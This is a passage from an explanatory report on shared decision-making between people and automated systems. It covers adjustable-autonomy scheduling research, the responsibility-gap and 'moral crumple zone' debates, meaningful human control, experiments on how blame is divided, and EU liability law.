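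Scerri and colleagues prove this more generally. If the harm from delay grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays the same, software that was right to ask should never take the decision back. It should do so only if the harm starts to grow faster, an answer becomes less likely, or its own decision gets better. In an emergency, the harm from delay usually grows at an increasing rate, which strengthens the case for a time limit. But a wrong decision may also do enormous harm.

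### The new scheduler in daily use

No single time limit could work in the real office, because users took on average about five minutes to answer a message at their desks, an hour to answer one on a handheld computer, and two days to say whether they would give a talk. The new version of Friday therefore used the model to calculate the best action for each situation in advance, much as engineers do for the collision-avoidance table in ACAS X.

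The researchers estimated that, for a small meeting with the user at a desk, deciding without asking would score about 15 and asking first about 42. Waiting indefinitely for an answer scored −277, because they assumed that the harm from delay would grow exponentially as colleagues waited. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no better than deciding at once, since the answer would probably come too late.

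Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. None of the four serious errors happened again, and a single long postponement now scored better than a series of short ones.

This test ran much longer than the disaster game, and the users cared about the outcome because the meetings were their own. But the system's builders were among its users and judged its success, and they did not run the old and new versions side by side.

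Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case the program, Friday, classed them as late and delayed the meeting. Its authority over the schedule was enough to change their behaviour without any instruction to be punctual.

Users could limit that authority with rules that overrode the calculation. Some rules prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask the user in certain situations. These rules were useful because users could set them without first estimating how good their own decisions were. Managers of commercial buildings similarly set limits for cooling software.

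### What the model leaves out

The model compares people by the quality and speed of their decisions, not by rank. Suppose a commander's decision is worth 10 points but takes six minutes, while a deputy's is worth 8 and takes one. If each minute of delay subtracts 1 point, the commander's decision is worth 4 and the deputy's is worth 7, so the software should ask the deputy. But the deputy may lack the authority to decide. Someone would have to write a rule before the emergency requiring the software to ask the commander, as users of Electric Elves could require Friday to ask them.

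The model also does not deal with disagreement. Scerri and colleagues considered asking only one person at a time, and the first answer settles the matter. In a crew, someone may object after another person has answered, as the copilot of the Tupolev at Überlingen did a few seconds after the instructor had called for a descent. A system that accepts only the first answer would miss an important objection like this one. Waiting for everyone takes longer, and the team still needs a way to choose between their answers.

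The model also leaves out accountability. It deducts the same number of points for a mistaken cancellation whether the user or the software made it. In practice, it matters who has to explain the mistake to the division director. When there is a time limit for answering, people can be held responsible for a decision they never made, just because they were on the phone when the software asked. An organisation could avoid some of this by recording whether the person saw the question and how long they had to answer.

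### Asking people in newer systems

The question has come up again with AI agents that can carry out long tasks. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) say that users often specify the result they want much more clearly than the authority the agent has. They recommend returning to transfer-of-control strategies and extending them to cover matters such as permissions and whether an action can be undone. They also warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the time, context or expertise to make it.

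In a pilot study reported in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) had participants fly a simulated fighter mission in which they had to hit ground targets, refuel and avoid missiles. Participants flew without help, with an autopilot they could turn on, and with software that recommended taking over part of the flying and let them accept or refuse.

| | No help | Autopilot | Recommendations |
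|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Participants flew each condition twice, always without help first, then with the autopilot, then with recommendations. The mission stayed largely the same, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The recommending software could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, which the simpler autopilot could not. The software never took over without asking, so the study can't show whether asking helped. Each participant flew alone, so no other crew member could disagree with a decision to accept a recommendation.

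Evidence about language models that coordinate whole teams needs even more caution. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) describes a simulated chemical emergency in which software divides the work between human experts and AI agents. It reports that unaided people took six and a half minutes to notice a second explosion, while the software started assigning tasks within ten seconds. But the figure meant to show this comparison is labelled "placeholder", so the result isn't yet evidence that such a coordinator works.

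*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design for a similar emergency but reports no test of it. Software coordinates the agencies at a disaster site, but an evacuation order needs the human incident commander's approval. The commander sees the reasons for the recommendation and has limited time to respond. In the example, the commander approves the order and adds another city block to the evacuation area. Being able to change the order is more useful than only being able to approve or reject it, and it resembles the editing that headquarters could do in AtomicOrchid.

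Anyone who builds such a system must also decide what happens if the commander doesn't answer in time. Counting silence as approval is the same kind of rule that cancelled the weekly research meeting, but counting it as refusal could leave people next to a chemical leak because a radio broke. The software could instead pass the question to a deputy, but only if the agencies have already agreed who that is and what the deputy may order.

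## Who is held responsible when a team follows or refuses software

An agency can name a deputy to respond to the software when the commander doesn't, but that does not settle who is to blame if the response is wrong. Some philosophers argue that it is fair to blame nobody for certain machine decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to find someone to blame anyway, often whoever was closest to the machine.

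### The argument that nobody is to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from a common view that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

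A machine that learns fits neither case, because its rules change while people are using it. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic patterns. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. It also could not have removed the error in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

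Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers could not control what it learned after they had finished, and may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Armies could hold the officer responsible anyway, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets.

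Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot foresee or control everything it does after they release it.
3. Its users can't either, if it works too fast for them or has information they lack.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer.
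5. So the machine may do harm for which it is fair to blame nobody.

Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society will not give up such machines, so morality and the law must address the gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use the weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

Step 2 does not fit most of the software in the earlier cases. TCAS II, the Patriot's classification program and computerised nuclear procedures follow rules that people wrote, and the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could identify what was wrong with the Patriot's rules. Step 3 fits much better. Matthias lists radar-based flight control and the computer that controls a nuclear power plant among the machines that people cannot properly supervise. Sparrow says that requiring human approval avoids the problem for a while, but a version of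 it remains when a pilot decides to fire because a computer has labelled something as an enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in almost the same position.

### Which step each reply rejects

One reply is that step 1 asks for too much foresight. A manufacturer that can't predict which passenger its lifts will strand can still predict that they will strand somebody. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate question. In practice that question may matter more. Whoever approved the use of Lavender's lists in Gaza, for example, reportedly knew the software's error rate.

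*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and rejects the idea that the lack of control in steps 2 and 3 comes from the technology. This explanation fits the Patriot cases, in which the Army cut training and left known faults in place. But "any" is too strong, since a learning system could still behave unexpectedly after an institution had tested it carefully.

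Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, separates practical worries, such as the spread of autonomous weapons, from the claim that a responsibility gap makes them wrong in principle. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects that claim as resting on an incoherent assumption. A critic could put the objection as a dilemma. If the machine makes the decision, the machine is to blame, and step 4 is wrong. If it doesn't, its behaviour comes from people's decisions, and step 2 or 3 is wrong.

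Sparrow answers that some agents fall in between, such as child soldiers. They make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children are too young to bear full responsibility. He thinks advanced weapons could be in the same position for a long time. The comparison requires a machine with something like purposes of its own, which is a lot to assume about a program that sets a power station's output. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses step 4 and calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

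Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible but reject his premise that responsibility requires control. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to be held responsible for whatever the machines do, in exchange for the prestige of the office.

Having someone agree to take the blame would give victims' families a person to question, and give that person a strong reason to demand better tests. But someone who agrees to take the blame may not deserve it. A general who signed in good faith and insisted on every reasonable test has done nothing wrong, even if it is right that he should resign. The proposal therefore works better for assigning accountability than for establishing guilt. It also works only if the person is free to refuse. Airline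 captains already accept a similar open-ended responsibility, because the law makes them responsible for the whole flight, but they don't choose the software on their flight deck.

An organisation could also accept responsibility in advance. It can pay compensation and change its training, which an individual officer usually can't. But it can protect managers who made bad decisions, unless a named person inside it has to answer for those decisions.

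Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) that this debate largely repeats older ones about responsibility. That seems right, since people disagreed long before computers about whether someone can deserve blame for an outcome they did not control.

### The operator as a "moral crumple zone"

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that an operator can take most of the blame for an accident they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

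One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The operators needed to know the water level but had no direct reading of it, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Managers had known for weeks that a filter was clogging and had kept the reactor running.

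Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled. By then the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but whenever a pilot did this, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

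French investigators cited the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish also blames the certification rules, which treat an autopilot as having worked properly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so that only the pilot can be found to have failed if the handover goes wrong.

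Elish's examples show that this happens, but not how often. She chose them to explain the idea, and she studied American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In her counterexample, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the public heard about the accidents. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity.

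The Patriot crews don't fit her pattern well, because the authorities publicly cleared them. The Überlingen controller fits it better. A bereaved father killed him in 2004, three years before a Swiss court convicted four other Skyguide employees.

An operator who is blamed too much may still be partly at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. The car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

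### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias and Sparrow argue that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. Elish describes whom people blame in practice, and she thinks they often choose the wrong person. Both claims can be true of the same accident. Perhaps nobody deserves the blame, but the public wants someone to answer for it and the operator is the first person named in the news.

The two problems need different remedies. If nobody is responsible, someone has to take on the responsibility, or the law has to compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. If the wrong person is being blamed, investigators should look instead at the managers and designers. Confusing the two problems can do harm, because an organisation worried about a responsibility gap may put an operator in front of a screen and declare them responsible, which closes the gap on paper but creates a crumple zone.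 *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to a legal scholar's defence of autonomous weapons, treats the gap and misplaced responsibility as separate dangers.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what kind of control would justify holding people responsible. They borrow from a theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They apply this to whole systems of people and machines, and get two conditions:

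- **Tracking.** The system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can give the right answers while relying on the wrong evidence. One image program learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It worked well, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testers therefore need to ask what a program would do in other circumstances, as well as whether it has been right so far.

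Both conditions can fail in a control room even when a person approves every order. In a hypothetical case, a power line is overloading and the software directs the shift supervisor to cut off district A within two minutes. District A has a hospital whose backup generator is out for repair. Cutting off district B, which has no hospital, would work equally well.

The software gives the order because the line is overloaded, and would not give it otherwise, so it tracks that fact. But it has no data about generators, so it would choose district A whether or not the hospital had backup power. The company wants to protect the patients, but the software's order does not respond to that reason, so tracking fails.

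Tracing also fails, because the engineer who built the software and the supervisor each have only half of the understanding it requires. The engineer knows that the software has no generator data but assumes the control room checks the hospitals. The supervisor, who knows she will have to answer for a blackout, assumes the software has already taken the hospitals into account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same kind of gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who know they are responsible for using it.

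The company could change the control room in several ways:

| Change | Tracking of the danger to patients | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| Engineers add generator data, but nobody explains the software's other limits to the supervisor | Met | Fails |
| The supervisor learns that the data is missing, but has no time to call the hospital | Fails | Met |
| The supervisor learns this, has the generator's status on her own screen and can choose district B | Met | Met |

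The software in the last row is the same as before. The conditions apply to people and machines together, so a supervisor can supply a fact that the software lacks if she has it and has time to use it. In the third row, she understands the danger but can't do anything about it. An investigator who looked only for someone who understood the system would still hold her responsible, making her a crumple zone.

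Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make that check reasonably easy. This is useful when the crew has only seconds to act, because a supervisor can ask about hospitals during a quiet shift, long before the line overloads. A supervisor who could have asked and didn't deserves some blame, even if two minutes was too short to act.

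The conditions for meaningful human control do not specify which reasons are relevant or how reliably the system must respond to them, so someone still has to decide. A system can also be under meaningful human control and do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to make an unlawful attack is guilty because he or she is in control of the weapon.

### How people divide the blame in experiments

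To test how people assign blame, researchers have described accidents to members of the public. The most relevant experiments are about cars, medicine and drones, not control rooms.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants who was to blame when a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, such as overriding a main driver who was on a safe course, participants blamed the driver at fault more, whether human or machine. When both made a mistake, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the person. As Elish's idea predicts, a person who failed to stop faulty software took more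 of the blame than the software did.

Medical experiments come closer to the situation of a trained operator who receives advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a patient came to harm. Software recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors who followed a recommendation for standard treatment less harshly than doctors who rejected one. They showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual treatment.

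Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no software. That share was 50 per cent when the software had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the software had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The pattern was similar but weaker for the cancer. Telling participants how often the software was wrong tended to make them blame the radiologist less.

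These figures give a radiologist who wants to avoid blame a reason to agree with the software. Suppose an operator faces the same odds of blame, and a mistake does equal harm either way. If the operator thinks the software has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of being blamed is:

following the software: *p* × 50 per cent

overriding it: (1 − *p*) × 73 per cent

These are equal when *p* is 73 ÷ (50 + 73), or about 0.59. Someone who only wanted to avoid blame would therefore follow the software until the chance of its being wrong reached 59 per cent, whereas someone who only wanted to prevent harm would override it once that chance passed 50 per cent. The figure is rough because it applies mock jurors' views of radiologists to a different job, but the bias towards following the software is clear.

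Whether the incentive to follow the software is harmful depends on the software's role. Aviation regulators want pilots to follow a collision-avoidance order even when they doubt it, so it makes sense to protect pilots who obey. But an analyst checking a list of targets is there to find the software's mistakes, and a rule that makes it safer for the analyst to agree weakens the check. An employer could reduce the incentive by judging a refusal on what the operator knew at the time, and by examining bad approvals as closely as bad refusals.

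Rank may also affect blame. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked people about a missile strike that could kill a child, with a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone making the decision. More than 80 per cent of those willing to judge the machines said each should launch the missile. But they blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they saw the human as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision. None of these experiments tests how people divide blame between a supervisor who orders an override and the operator who carries it out, so they can't show how much blame the most junior member of a team would receive.

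### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes organisations responsible for ensuring effective human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

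In the hypothetical control room, these articles would require the provider to make clear that generator data was missing, and the electricity company to train the supervisor. They would help with tracing and give some protection against crumple zones. An employer that gave the supervisor an override button but no training could not easily claim to have met its duty.

Both articles were due to apply to the first high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

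The Act would not cover many of the cases in this report, even in Europe. It excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves civil aviation mostly to its own regulator. Its definition of AI also generally excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote, which would leave out TCAS II and many computerised procedures.

### When the maker has to pay

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether or not it uses AI, so a maker whose defective program injures someone must pay compensation even if nobody was negligent. The injured person must normally prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

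This avoids much of the responsibility gap, because the victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen what the program would do. Matthias notes that society already uses insurance and taxes to spread the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault.

Under the directive, a maker whose defective program injures a member of the public owes that person the same compensation even if an operator's mistake contributed to the injury. The maker may still try to recover some of the money from the operator's employer under national law.

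If the software's order was correct and the operator refused it, the program probably wasn't defective, and the injured person has to claim against the employer under national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

Only people can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, so an electricity company can't use it to recover lost income. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents covered by international treaties. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that go on the market or into service after that date. A control room could therefore run older software for years under the previous rules from 1985, which don't clearly treat software as a product.
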